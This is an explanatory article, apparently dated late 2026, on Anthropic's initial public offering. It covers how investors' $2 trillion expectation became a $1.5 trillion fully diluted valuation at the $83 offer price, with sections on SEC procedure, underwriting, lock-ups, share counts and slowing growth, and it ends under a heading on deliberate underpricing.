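# Anthropic's 2026 IPO and the $2 trillion valuation its investors expected

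## What is Anthropic, and how does a company go public?

Anthropic is the San Francisco company that makes the Claude artificial-intelligence models. In August 2026, six of its backers told the *Financial Times* that they expected it to join the stock market in October at a value of about $2 trillion. It listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November instead, at $83 a share. Its initial public offering (IPO), or first sale of shares to the public, raised more money than any before it. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) gives the company's value at its debut as $1.5 trillion.

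Anthropic had not yet published a share price or audited accounts when the six backers spoke, but it had published both by the day of the listing. The steps in between mostly followed the procedure for any large company going public in the United States, and the two figures are hard to compare without knowing that procedure.

### The company and its private backers

Anthropic was founded in 2021, according to *Anthropic Raises $65B Series H at $965B Post-Money Valuation* (2026), a notice from Orrick, the law firm that has advised it on every round of fundraising. Two of its seven co-founders run the company, Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president and chair of the board. Anthropic trains large language models, which are programs that read and write text and computer code, and charges for their use. Individuals can subscribe, but businesses are the main customers. They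 use the models, called Claude, inside their own software or through products such as Claude Code, a programming tool, and can buy access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Anthropic's choice of customers affected how investors saw the company. In June 2026, Axios's *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* placed Anthropic ahead of its rivals OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) and credited this mostly to an early focus on business customers. Axios also thought this focus could become a weakness, since some companies were already reconsidering their AI spending and looking at cheaper models.

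Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The founders and a body of trustees keep control of the listed company through several special classes of shares, regardless of what the public buys.

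Before the listing, Anthropic raised money privately in lettered rounds. Series G, in February 2026, valued the company at $380 billion (Quartz, 2026). On 28 May, Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion in Series H at a post-money valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). A post-money valuation includes the cash investors have just put in, so the company was valued at $900 billion before the investment. The post-money figure was about two and a half times the valuation of roughly three months earlier, and it moved Anthropic past OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up in the world.

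At a valuation of $965 billion, the $65 billion raised in this round buys a little under 7% of Anthropic's shares, and the valuation comes from applying the price of those shares to all the rest. The $65 billion included $15 billion already promised by hyperscalers, the operators of the largest data centres, and $5 billion of that came from Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also invested. A supplier that expects Anthropic to spend heavily on chips or data centres may accept a higher share price than a pension fund would. That is a reason for some caution about the $965 billion, but not a decisive one, because the round was led by four investment firms with no such business to win (Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia).

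Anthropic already had plenty of cash when it filed to go public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) counted from the registration papers that the company had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion on hand.

### The confidential draft

A company must register any sale of shares to the American public with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, unless it qualifies for an exemption. The usual registration statement for an IPO is Form S-1. Most of it is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, its finances, the risks and the terms of the sale. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, a guide for the public, notes that a newly listed company typically has no history of public reporting, so buyers often can't find this information anywhere else.

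SEC staff will review a draft S-1 privately before the company files it publicly, and the draft needs no signatures or fee, according to the SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024). This lets a company learn what the regulator objects to, and change its mind about listing, before competitors and journalists see its finances.

Anthropic took this route on 1 June 2026, four days after it announced the Series H round. Anthropic (2026) said that the draft gave it "the option to go public after the SEC completes its review", and that it had not yet set a price or a number of shares. The statement was very short because a company may not offer its shares before it files a registration statement, and a confidential draft does not count as a filing. The rule Anthropic relied on permits little more than a notice that an offering may come.

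Outsiders didn't know when Anthropic would list. Axios estimated that it could do so as early as mid-August if it moved as fast as SpaceX, which went public in June. But almost 21 weeks passed between the confidential draft and the public S-1.

During this wait, SEC staff check the company's draft for disclosure that breaks the rules, conflicts with accounting standards or leaves something material unclear, and the company revises it in reply. The staff do not judge whether the shares are a good investment, and their clearance does not guarantee that the prospectus is complete or accurate. The SEC publishes its comment letters and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026 at the earliest.

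The other is a round of early investor meetings, known as "testing the waters", in which the company and its banks privately sound out large investors before the formal sales tour. SEC rules have let companies of any size hold these meetings since 2019. The company gets some idea of what funds might pay before it has to name a price in public, and the funds get a first look at the business. The $2 trillion forecast dates from this period, when the draft was still with the regulator.

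### The public filing and the sales tour

Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October. A company that first files confidentially must publish its S-1 and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before it begins the road show, the tour on which executives and bankers pitch the company to large investors. This gives those investors time to read the filing before anyone asks them to order shares.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that the 15-day rule survived when the SEC loosened the confidential process in 2025. Orrick's *Making IPOs Great Again* (2026) records that members of an SEC committee discussed shortening or scrapping it in May 2026, with smaller companies in mind. Anthropic's timing matched the rule exactly, as the company filed its proposed price range on 10 November, 15 days after 26 October.

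The first public S-1 must be complete in most respects, with signatures and signed audit reports, but it can leave out the price. A company of Anthropic's size must include three years of audited accounts. Anthropic left blanks on the cover page for the number of shares, the total proceeds and both ends of the price range. Readers in late October could therefore study the accounts but had no official figure for what the company thought it was worth.

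That changed with the amendment of 10 November, in which Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). A company can change its price range, or price its shares outside it, once it knows how much demand there is.

### Underwriters, pricing and the first trade

Underwriters, the investment banks that manage and sell an IPO, find out how much demand there is for the shares. Anthropic used 22 of them, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Underwriters ask their clients how many shares each would buy and at what price, then compile the answers into an order book. They use it to recommend an offer price, but the company makes the final decision. The underwriters then buy the shares from the company at a small discount to the offer price and resell them to their clients,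 keeping the discount as their pay.

The banks have reasons to want both a higher and a lower offer price. A higher price raises more money for the company and usually earns the banks a larger fee. But the banks also have to sell every share, and they want the clients who buy to be pleased afterwards, so they have a reason to set the price somewhat below what investors would pay. If the shares then jump on the first day, those clients have made a quick profit and the company has probably sold too cheaply. The SEC bulletin describes the offer price as "a negotiated estimate" and warns that it may bear little relation to the later trading price.

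On 18 November the SEC declared Anthropic's registration effective, which allowed the share sale to go ahead. The same day, Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, above the top of its range. Trading began on Nasdaq the next morning under the symbol ANT. The shares opened at $111.50, and Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, recorded a close of just over $97. Only buyers chosen by the underwriters could pay the $83 price. In most IPOs these buyers are largely funds and wealthy clients, while ordinary investors more often buy afterwards at the market price.

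Anthropic had also given the underwriters an over-allotment option, which let them buy up to 147 million more shares from the company within 30 days, at the offer price less their discount. This is 15% on top of the 980 million shares the company had already committed to deliver. The underwriters sell their clients all 1.127 billion shares at the start, so they owe 147 million shares that they do not yet have. If the price drops below $83, they can buy the missing shares in the market for less than they sold them for, and their buying helps to hold the price up. If the price rises, they can avoid a loss by exercising the option and buying the shares from the company instead.

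Anthropic's shares rose at first, and the underwriters had used the whole option by the time the sale closed on 20 November. Press reports therefore give two sizes for the IPO. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) gives $81.3 billion, the amount before the option, while Anthropic's closing statement (2026) gives about $93.5 billion, the amount after it. Either amount is a record, since SpaceX, the previous holder, had raised $75 billion in June.

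Anthropic received about $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion, before fees. The remaining $2 billion or so went to existing shareholders who sold some of their stock in the offering. Alongside the IPO, the company also sold $26 billion of non-voting shares privately, at the same price of $83 a share, to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip maker TSMC. Some of the money came from firms that supply Anthropic with chips and computing capacity, as in the May round.

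### The lock-up

Most shares in a newly listed company do not trade right away. Founders, employees and early investors usually sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time after the IPO, most often 180 days according to the SEC. This prevents a rush of sales in the first week by holders who might have waited years to cash in. Many of them can still sell at once when the lock-up ends, and other investors can sell somewhat earlier in anticipation.

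Anthropic spread the release of existing holders' shares over many dates. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported in August that the company was working on a plan to let existing holders sell in the IPO itself and was considering longer lock-ups than usual. Those holders ended up supplying only about 2% of the shares in the offering. The lock-up was shorter than usual for some holders' shares and longer for others'. The fund manager Michael Kramer described the schedule in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Directors and officers other than the founders, along with current and former staff and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Further batches of 303 to 353 million can be sold from 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February. Another 1.7 billion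 follow shortly after Anthropic reports its 2026 results, and the releases continue in stages over the next year.

By early February, holders will have been free to sell about 1.6 billion shares beyond the 1.127 billion in the IPO. Kramer expects that supply to hold down the price. He may be right, but he concedes that holders who are allowed to sell won't necessarily do so. Anthropic had also published the dates in its prospectus, so buyers could take them into account before investing.

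### Four measures

There is more than one way to count a company's shares. About 13.4 billion Anthropic shares existed after the offering, but the lock-up and similar agreements cover about 15.5 billion. The larger figure includes shares that Anthropic has not issued but may have to, either to employees with options and stock awards or to lenders with convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

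Basic market value is the share price times the number of existing shares. Fully diluted valuation also counts those that would exist if options, stock awards and convertible securities became shares. The $1.5 trillion valuation at Anthropic's listing was fully diluted, and the basic market value that day was a good deal lower.

Revenue figures can be similarly ambiguous. Run-rate revenue, also called annualised revenue, is recent revenue scaled up to a year, for example one month's sales times twelve. Anthropic's run rate passed $47 billion in May 2026, but the company had not necessarily taken in that much over any twelve months. A fast-growing company's run rate can be several times its sales for the last full year. The company will take in that amount over the following year only if customers keep spending at least as much as they did in the period used to calculate it.

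A revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by its yearly revenue, so both ambiguities affect it. A company valued at $100 billion might have had $4 billion in revenue last year and have a run rate of $10 billion now. Its multiple is 25 using last year's revenue and 10 using the run rate, so one analyst can call it expensive and another reasonable without either making a mistake.

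## Who expected $2 trillion in August 2026, and on what grounds?

The six backers who spoke to the *Financial Times* in mid-August 2026 expected Anthropic to list in October at $2 trillion or more. That was over twice its $965 billion valuation in the May funding round. Only six or seven companies in the world were worth at least $2 trillion.

The forecast came from Anthropic's backers, not the company. Several said senior executives had not settled on a target, even privately, according to Dina's *Anthropic's $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch* (2026). The backers had built their own financial models, based largely on Anthropic's recent growth, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Could Seek $2 Trillion Valuation in Record IPO* (2026). Anthropic, which could say little in public after its June filing, declined to comment.

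Headlines soon presented the backers' expectation as the company's plan. Fortune's *Anthropic targets $2 trillion IPO in October* (2026) appeared on 13 August, the same day as the first reports. By 29 September, an article by Kitson (2026) was headlined *Anthropic confirms IPO in November with a $2tn valuation*, although Anthropic had not confirmed any valuation.

### From revenue to a valuation

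The backers based the valuation on revenue, expecting the run rate to rise from $47 billion in May to between $100 billion and $120 billion by the end of the year. That forecast was in line with recent growth. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic could raise $100bn, ten times Europe's largest listing in decades* that the run rate had reached $65 billion by July. If it had kept growing at the same percentage rate as between mid-May and the end of July, it would have passed $120 billion by the end of December.

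They also needed a revenue multiple, which was much harder to justify. No company like Anthropic was listed in the United States, so investors looked at other businesses benefiting from AI spending. The software company Palantir and the cloud provider Nebius had both traded at roughly 55 times revenue during the year. A $2 trillion valuation was 43 times the run rate Anthropic had announced in May, but only 17 to 20 times the run rate its backers expected by December.

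One investor thought $2 trillion was too low. A company growing 800% a year should trade at 30 times revenue "at the incredibly low end", the investor told the *Financial Times*, and "that would make them a $3 trillion company". That valuation requires $100 billion in revenue, which Anthropic did not yet have. At the May run rate, 30 times revenue is about $1.4 trillion. The $2 trillion and $3 trillion estimates could therefore rest on the same revenue forecast and differ only in the multiple.

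Some valuations used forecasts for later years. On 14 August, the Reuters reporter Wang wrote in *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast* that Anthropic was projecting revenue of that size for 2028, and that bankers and investors were applying multiples to forecasts. A $2 trillion valuation would be about ten times that revenue. Investors don't usually look two years ahead, though backers of the chip maker Cerebras did so before its IPO earlier in the year. So even if investors built their own models, an important input to some of those models probably came from Anthropic.

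The 2028 projection also weakens the argument for $3 trillion. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so reaching $100 billion a year later would mean growing elevenfold. Going from there to $200 billion of revenue in 2028 would only mean doubling. Investors pay a high multiple for growth still to come, and an investor who accepted Anthropic's projection could not also assume that 800% annual growth would last. Anthropic may have made the projection deliberately cautious, however, since a newly listed company does not want to miss its first forecasts.

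The $2 trillion valuation was harder to justify by profits. In *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings*, Gerut (2026) applied the average price-to-earnings ratios of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, and found that Anthropic would need to earn $59 billion to $79 billion a year to be worth $2 trillion. Amazon had earned $77.7 billion in its latest financial year, while Anthropic was only approaching an operating profit. Avery Marquez of Renaissance Capital, a firm that researches IPOs, told Gerut that the $2 trillion number was "definitely jolting", but that it seemed less crazy because Anthropic was nearing operating profitability.

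### The backers' interest in a high figure

Anthropic's backers owned its shares, so they stood to gain if others expected a high price. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Investors Think It's Worth $2 Trillion* sarcastically called their estimate "a totally unbiased figure, we're sure".

A published forecast could help existing shareholders in at least two ways. A fund manager who has read "$2 trillion" for two months may see $1.6 trillion as a bargain. And if the forecast leads to a higher offer price, Anthropic can raise the same money by selling fewer shares, which leaves existing shareholders with more of the company. To raise $100 billion, it would have to sell about 5% of its shares at a $2 trillion valuation, but nearly 7% at $1.5 trillion.

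Investors in rival companies could benefit too. Evan Schlossman, whose fund has a stake in OpenAI, told Gerut that the $2 trillion figure was "exciting" because strong demand for Anthropic would suggest similar demand for OpenAI. In July, Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, which was an early investor in Anthropic, shared an outside estimate of Anthropic's run rate. The estimate was $74.1 billion, 14% more than the $65 billion later reported for the end of that month.

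None of this makes the forecast wrong. The backers had put money into the company, and some probably knew more about its sales than any outsider did in August. They also shared bad news. Export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models briefly in June, and according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is heading toward the largest IPO ever* (2026), two investors said this slowed revenue growth that month. Early investors also usually face a lock-up, so they gain little from a price that jumps on the first day and collapses before they can sell.

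A bigger problem is that all six had already invested in Anthropic. The price of an IPO depends on people who haven't bought yet, and some of them were less sure. David Merkel of the investment firm Aleph Investments told Wang that Anthropic could get a $2 trillion valuation, but "I just wonder if it would stay there over time".

### Bloomberg's report and the SpaceX record

A week after the *Financial Times* story, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic expected its IPO to raise at least as much money as SpaceX's. The report, syndicated in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX's record IPO size or top it* (2026), relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the plans could still change. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, had recently led briefings for investors, which "skirted the question of valuation".

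SpaceX had priced its IPO on 11 June. It raised $75 billion by selling 555.56 million shares at $135 each, as Wang reported in *Musk's SpaceX prices record $75 billion IPO at $135 a share*. The previous IPO record was Saudi Aramco's $25.6 billion. SpaceX's underwriters then bought another 83.3 million shares through their over-allotment option, which brought the total to about $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Bloomberg put the total at $86.2 billion, which is the value of all the shares at $135 each.

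Anthropic could therefore have matched SpaceX by raising either $75 billion or $85.7 billion, depending on whether the over-allotment counted.

The offer price valued SpaceX at $1.77 trillion, a basic market value based on 13.08 billion shares. Anthropic had not published a share count in August, so outsiders could not work out what share price $2 trillion implied, or whether it was a basic or a fully diluted figure. If it was fully diluted, Anthropic's basic value would have been lower than $2 trillion, and would have beaten SpaceX's record by less than the difference between the two published figures.

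On 21 August the *New York Times* reported a higher figure for the money Anthropic might raise. Two unnamed sources told the newspaper that Anthropic's bankers had told potential investors the company could seek more than $100 billion, which could value it at about $2 trillion. Some later coverage rounded this to "around $100 billion", but AFP (2026) quotes the newspaper's wording as "more than". At a $2 trillion valuation, $100 billion of shares would be 5% of the company, almost exactly the fraction that SpaceX sold.

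By then Anthropic's own bankers were reportedly using the backers' $2 trillion figure too. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier reports, since bankers can mention a figure to see how investors react while the executives say nothing about valuation. But the bankers' reported use of the figure makes it harder to believe that the company had none in mind.

### Offer price or trading price

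A forecast of an IPO valuation can refer to the price the company sets or to the price once the shares trade, and the two can differ greatly. SpaceX's shares rose 19% on their first day, which lifted its market value above $2 trillion, according to Reuters' *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe* (2026). That was over $300 billion more than its offer price implied.

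The six backers seem to have meant the valuation at the offer price. Accounts of their forecast describe the valuation Anthropic would seek in the IPO and compare it with SpaceX's $1.77 trillion, which was set by the offer price. The investor who spoke of $3 trillion was talking about where the shares should "trade", so that figure was an opinion about the company's market value and had no date.

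If the backers meant the trading price, their forecast was more modest. A Renaissance Capital strategist told Reuters in June that most IPOs rise 10% to 15% when trading starts. A company that reached $2 trillion after that rise would have sold its shares at a valuation of $1.74 trillion to $1.82 trillion.

Only one of the investors quoted before the public filing predicted both Anthropic's valuation at the IPO price and its valuation once trading began. In mid-October, a venture capitalist who had backed Anthropic early and did not want to be named told Tully (2026), in *An early Anthropic backer predicts a $2.4 trillion IPO pop, topping SpaceX*, that the company would go public at a valuation of around $1.8 trillion and then trade at $2.3 trillion to $2.4 trillion. The investor thought the higher range reflected the company's underlying worth and that the valuation would not quickly fall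 back.

That forecast implies a rise of 28% to 33%, well above SpaceX's. If Anthropic raised $100 billion at the lower valuation, the buyers would soon hold shares worth about $130 billion. Some discount is normal, but $30 billion is a large one, and an investor who expected it needed a reason why Anthropic would not charge more.

### Bets before the listing

People who owned no Anthropic shares could also bet on its IPO. On the prediction market Polymarket, the odds that Anthropic would have the largest IPO of 2026 were quickly approaching SpaceX's by 18 August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic Touted To Beat Elon Musk's SpaceX As Largest IPO In 2026* (2026). A trader could be right about that ranking without having any view on the $2 trillion valuation. The Information had reported before SpaceX's listing that Polymarket offered its bets on private companies only to customers outside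 the United States. A popular contract on SpaceX's value at the end of its first day had drawn just $3 million in trading, compared with the $75 billion offering.

Perpetual futures implied a specific valuation for Anthropic. These contracts have no expiry date and let traders bet on a share price without owning the share. Before a company lists, they are bets on its share price after trading begins. *Pre-IPO Perpetuals Pass Anthropic Test* (Basar, 2026) describes them as a round-the-clock indication of demand. *Anthropic's value for IPO reaches around $2tn due to the AI boom* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the contracts on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency trading platform, had implied a peak value of almost $2.36 trillion and stood at about $2.15 trillion in mid-September. Heng Yu Lee of the trading firm DWF Labs saw real demand behind these prices but warned that they mainly measured sentiment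 until Anthropic published its S-1.

SpaceX's listing is a reason to read them with caution. On the morning of its debut, similar contracts traded at about $176, but the shares opened at $150, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *AI抛售潮压不住市场热情！* (2026). Traders correctly expected the shares to open above the $135 offer price, but the contracts were 17% too high. If the September contracts on Anthropic were too high by the same proportion, the corrected valuation would be about $1.8 trillion. One earlier case is not enough to make this correction reliable, but it suggests that the $2.15 trillion figure did not independently confirm the backers' figure, especially since the traders had been reading about $2 trillion for a month.

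Before the August reports, investors had traded Anthropic's private shares at a much lower valuation of $1.2 trillion, according to Stanciuc. The buyers could not easily resell their shares, which usually lowers the price, and they bought before the latest revenue figures came out.

The $2 trillion figure still appeared in headlines on 15 October, when Geo News published *Anthropic eyes $2tr valuation as IPO plans gather pace* (2026). About a week later, three days before the public filing, EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Valuation Reports Range From $1.5 Trillion to $2 Trillion* (2026) described two newer reports. Bloomberg reported that investors were discussing a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, while Reuters reported that some were discussing about $1.5 trillion.

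## Why did an October listing at $2 trillion become a November listing at $1.5 trillion?

Investors first expected Anthropic to publish its prospectus soon after Labor Day (7 September 2026). That day, *Anthropic postpones IPO until October and aims for a valuation of $2tn* (Kitson, 2026) cited a Reuters report that publication had been delayed to the end of the month. Anthropic now planned to start its sales tour in mid-October and finish the IPO before the US midterm elections on 3 November.

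That timetable was feasible. If the prospectus had come out on 30 September, the 15-day rule would have let the tour begin on 15 October. Anthropic eventually took eight days to go from a price range to a final price, and at that pace it would have set the price by about 23 October.

But before it could publish its prospectus, Anthropic had to finish arranging a $15 billion revolving credit facility, a loan that a company can draw on, repay and draw on again, and then meet the banks' analysts. Companies typically publish several weeks after such meetings, but Anthropic hoped to shorten the gap because the analysts already knew the business well. Kitson's report warned that the dates could move again.

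By 29 September, Kitson was giving November as the listing date. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic's June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026) reported the same day that the company aimed to start trading in the week of 16 November, which it did. The whole delay therefore arose while the draft filing was still confidential. Kitson's only general explanation was that such shifts are common for companies dealing with regulation and volatile markets.

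The expected price did not move with the date at first. Both of Kitson's September articles still mentioned $2 trillion.

However, the delay meant that buyers also saw figures for July to September, when growth slowed. Under SEC rules, a company's accounts become too old for a prospectus 135 days after the period they cover. Accounts to the end of June would have been enough for an October IPO, but they expired on 12 November, a week before the listing.

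### The October investor meeting

Large investors heard about the slowdown before the public did. On Wednesday 14 October, about when the sales tour should have started, Anthropic held a private meeting for potential investors in San Francisco. It reported that revenue growth was still rapid but slowing, according to The Information's *Anthropic's Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation*. Some attendees left expecting that the company would have to hold down its valuation target.

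About a week later, Reuters reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion, while Bloomberg reported $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. Reuters attributed the lower figure to discussions among some attendees, according to EconoTimes.

Both reports could be accurate, since investors at the same meeting may disagree about a company's value and the two news agencies may have talked to different investors. The potential buyers also stood to gain from talk of a low price, just as the backers who spoke in August, who already owned shares, stood to gain from talk of a high one. The $1.5 trillion figure therefore deserves some of the same suspicion as the $2 trillion one, although it turned out to be closer to the offer price.

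By early November there was also talk of an even lower valuation, $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to a Reuters report that Quartz picked up.

### From a range of $70 to $78 to a price of $83

On 9 November an Anthropic representative emailed bankers a version of the paperwork with about 866.7 million shares at $70 to $80 each, then wrote again to say that the pricing figures were incorrect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) collected the press accounts. Reuters could not find out what was wrong with the figures, while The Information reported that Anthropic's outside lawyers had sent the wrong documents.

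The 10 November filing offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78. At the top of the range, the sale would have raised $64.4 billion, compared with $69.3 billion under the withdrawn terms. A last-minute cut or a mix-up of drafts would explain the difference equally well.

Even $69.3 billion would have been less than the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. Bloomberg had reported in August that Anthropic expected to match or beat SpaceX, but on the terms of 10 November it could do so only by counting shares beyond those it had committed to sell to the public. Singh wrote in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that the company was seeking up to $90.4 billion, which is the $64.4 billion plus the $26 billion of non-voting shares that it was selling privately to seven companies.

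Eight days later Anthropic raised both the price and the number of shares. The offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, 12% above the middle of the range and 6% above the top. The company sold all 155 million of the additional shares, while existing holders sold 23.6 million, the same number planned as of 10 November. The IPO raised $81.3 billion before the over-allotment, about a quarter more than the earlier maximum, and broke SpaceX's record after all.

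Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that strong demand had pushed the price well beyond expectations. The change in terms supports that account, because Anthropic got both a higher price and a larger sale, and a company struggling to find buyers may have to choose between them.

Anthropic said total proceeds, including the over-allotment and the private sale, were about $119.5 billion. The company received roughly $117.6 billion of this before fees. In August, the *New York Times* had reported that Anthropic might raise more than $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion. The company raised that much at a lower valuation by issuing more shares.

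### The first day and the weeks after

The shares opened on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the $83 offer price. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) said this put the company on track for a $2 trillion valuation. The shares closed at just over $97, up 17% from the offer price but down about 13% from the opening price.

Market-data sites give conflicting closing prices for the period since then. For the first days of December, some show closes near $120 and others near $92. Neither figure is safe to rely on until an established source confirms it.

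### Counting the shares

Within about ten days in November, readers could find Anthropic valued at $1 trillion, $1.3 trillion, $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. Much of the variation came from writers using different share counts.

Cape Fear Advisors, a newsletter Greg Collins writes from company filings, compared the headlines of 10 November in *How to Read an AI Headline* (2026). It found valuations from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion, all based on the same price range. The lower figure is the middle of the range, $74, times 13.09 billion shares. The higher figure is the top of the range, $78, times about 18 billion shares. *Anthropic to seek $1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO* (Morrow and Gold, 2026) evidently used a share count close to the larger one.

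The 13.09 billion figure, which Bot Mutiny found in the filing, is the number of shares Anthropic expected to exist after the offering. It leaves out 1.77 billion shares that option holders could buy and 1.07 billion that Anthropic had promised as stock awards. Adding these gives 15.93 billion. Bot Mutiny added no other shares, and its highest valuation was $1.24 trillion.

Amazon's convertible notes account for most of the rest of the gap. They convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, whatever the share price. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) uses the final prospectus to value the notes at about $152.8 billion at the offer price. A valuation that omits them leaves out about a tenth of the company's value.

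The 10 November share counts need updating for the actual sale. Including the over-allotment, Anthropic sold 302 million more shares than it had planned. The seven companies in the private sale received 38 million fewer shares than they would have at $74, because they had committed a fixed $26 billion and the price was higher. If the November count already included their shares, about 13.35 billion shares existed once the sale closed. Options, stock awards and Amazon's notes bring the total to about 18.04 billion.

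At $83 a share, 18.04 billion shares are worth $1.497 trillion. This matches the reported $1.5 trillion almost exactly, which is good evidence that the share count is right and includes the notes. The valuations of about $1.3 trillion reported after the first day's close must have been based on existing shares, since $1.3 trillion divided by $97 is 13.4 billion.

| Share price | Basic market value (13.35 billion shares) | Fully diluted valuation (18.04 billion shares) |
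|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer price) | $1.11 trillion | $1.50 trillion |
| $97 (first close) | $1.30 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| $111.50 (first trade) | $1.49 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
| $150 | $2.00 trillion | $2.71 trillion |

So Anthropic reaches a $2 trillion valuation at about $111 a share on the fully diluted count, and at about $150 on the count of existing shares. Its first trade was above $111, but the stock had fallen back below that price by the close. The uncertainty about the early December price matters because a close of $120 would mean a fully diluted valuation of almost $2.2 trillion, while a close of $92 would mean less than $1.7 trillion.

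The table also suggests that the October reports may have differed because they counted shares differently. At about $111 a share, Anthropic had a basic market value of nearly $1.5 trillion and a fully diluted valuation of $2 trillion, so Reuters' sources and some of Bloomberg's could have had the same share price in mind. But there is no direct evidence that they did, and The Information's account of the October meeting suggests that investors did disagree.

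The backers who forecast $2 trillion in August probably meant a fully diluted figure. They knew Anthropic's value from its private rounds, and those valuations seem to have been fully diluted too. EconoTimes multiplied the company's June share price by 16.94 billion fully diluted shares and got $998 billion, close to the May round's $965 billion valuation. Counting only existing shares would have given a much lower number.

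On that reading, the $2 trillion forecast equals about $111 a share, and the IPO valued each share at $83, a quarter less. The IPO value was still about 40% higher than the June price, which was about $59 by EconoTimes' calculation.

SpaceX had a basic market value of $1.77 trillion at its IPO. Anthropic's was $1.11 trillion at its offer price, although its IPO raised more money than SpaceX's.

### Slower growth

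Slower growth is the best-supported explanation for why buyers in November paid a quarter less than the backers had predicted in August. The Information linked it directly to lower price expectations among people who had attended the October meeting, and reports of valuations well below $2 trillion became more common after that meeting. The filings later confirmed the slowdown. Mowshowitz listed it among the main points of the S-1, although he thought growth would probably pick up in the fourth quarter.

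The August forecast was also particularly sensitive to growth, because it depended on the run rate reaching $100 billion to $120 billion by December. The run rate had risen by about 14% a month between mid-May and the end of July, from $47 billion to $65 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was then $17.0 billion, according to the amended filing as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

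The size of the slowdown depends on what the $65 billion measured. If it was July's revenue times twelve, August and September together brought in about $11.6 billion, and growth had dropped to 4% or 5% a month. At that pace, the run rate would reach about $80 billion by the end of the year. The backers' $2 trillion valuation was 17 to 20 times the run rate they expected, and applying the same multiples to $80 billion gives roughly $1.3 trillion to $1.6 trillion. On these assumptions, slower growth is enough to explain the entire fall in valuation.

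But if the $65 billion reflected only the last days of July, growth had slowed less, to 9% or 10% a month. The run rate could still reach $100 billion by the end of December, and the backers' revenue forecast would be roughly on course. In that case, either something else lowered the price or buyers were paying less because they feared growth would slow further.

Such a fear would have been reasonable. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 29 October 2026) estimated what a buyer at $2 trillion would earn over ten years. If the third quarter's slowdown continued, revenue in the next year would be about $82 billion, and the buyer would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% available on US government bonds. If growth instead returned to the slowest of eight rates measured from the filing, revenue would be about $193 billion, and the buyer would earn 11.4% to 13.9% a year.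 Both cases assume that revenue would then grow as fast as it did at Alphabet, Google's parent company, in Alphabet's best decade.

If the company performs the same, a buyer who pays $1.5 trillion earns about three percentage points more each year than one who pays $2 trillion. In the worse case, this raises the annual return to between 5% and 7.5%, which is at least as good as the return on the bonds. The newsletter's model is simple and its assumption about Alphabet is generous, but it shows why investors who could not tell whether the slowdown would last might accept $1.5 trillion and refuse $2 trillion.

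### Weak markets

There is less evidence that weak markets lowered the valuation. Stan reported that the main US share indexes fell to seven-month lows on 19 November, the day Anthropic began trading, on worries about the outlook for AI. They were therefore lower than in August, when the backers made their forecast. The backers had based their revenue multiple partly on other companies' share prices, so a general fall in those prices would have reduced the valuation the same method produced.

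The timing doesn't fit well, though. Investors were already talking about $1.5 trillion in October, and Anthropic raised its price between 10 and 18 November, just before the indexes reached their lows. A nervous market may have kept the offer price from going higher still, but it better explains why the shares fell from $111.50 to $97 on the first day, when the indexes were falling too.

### Deliberate underpricing

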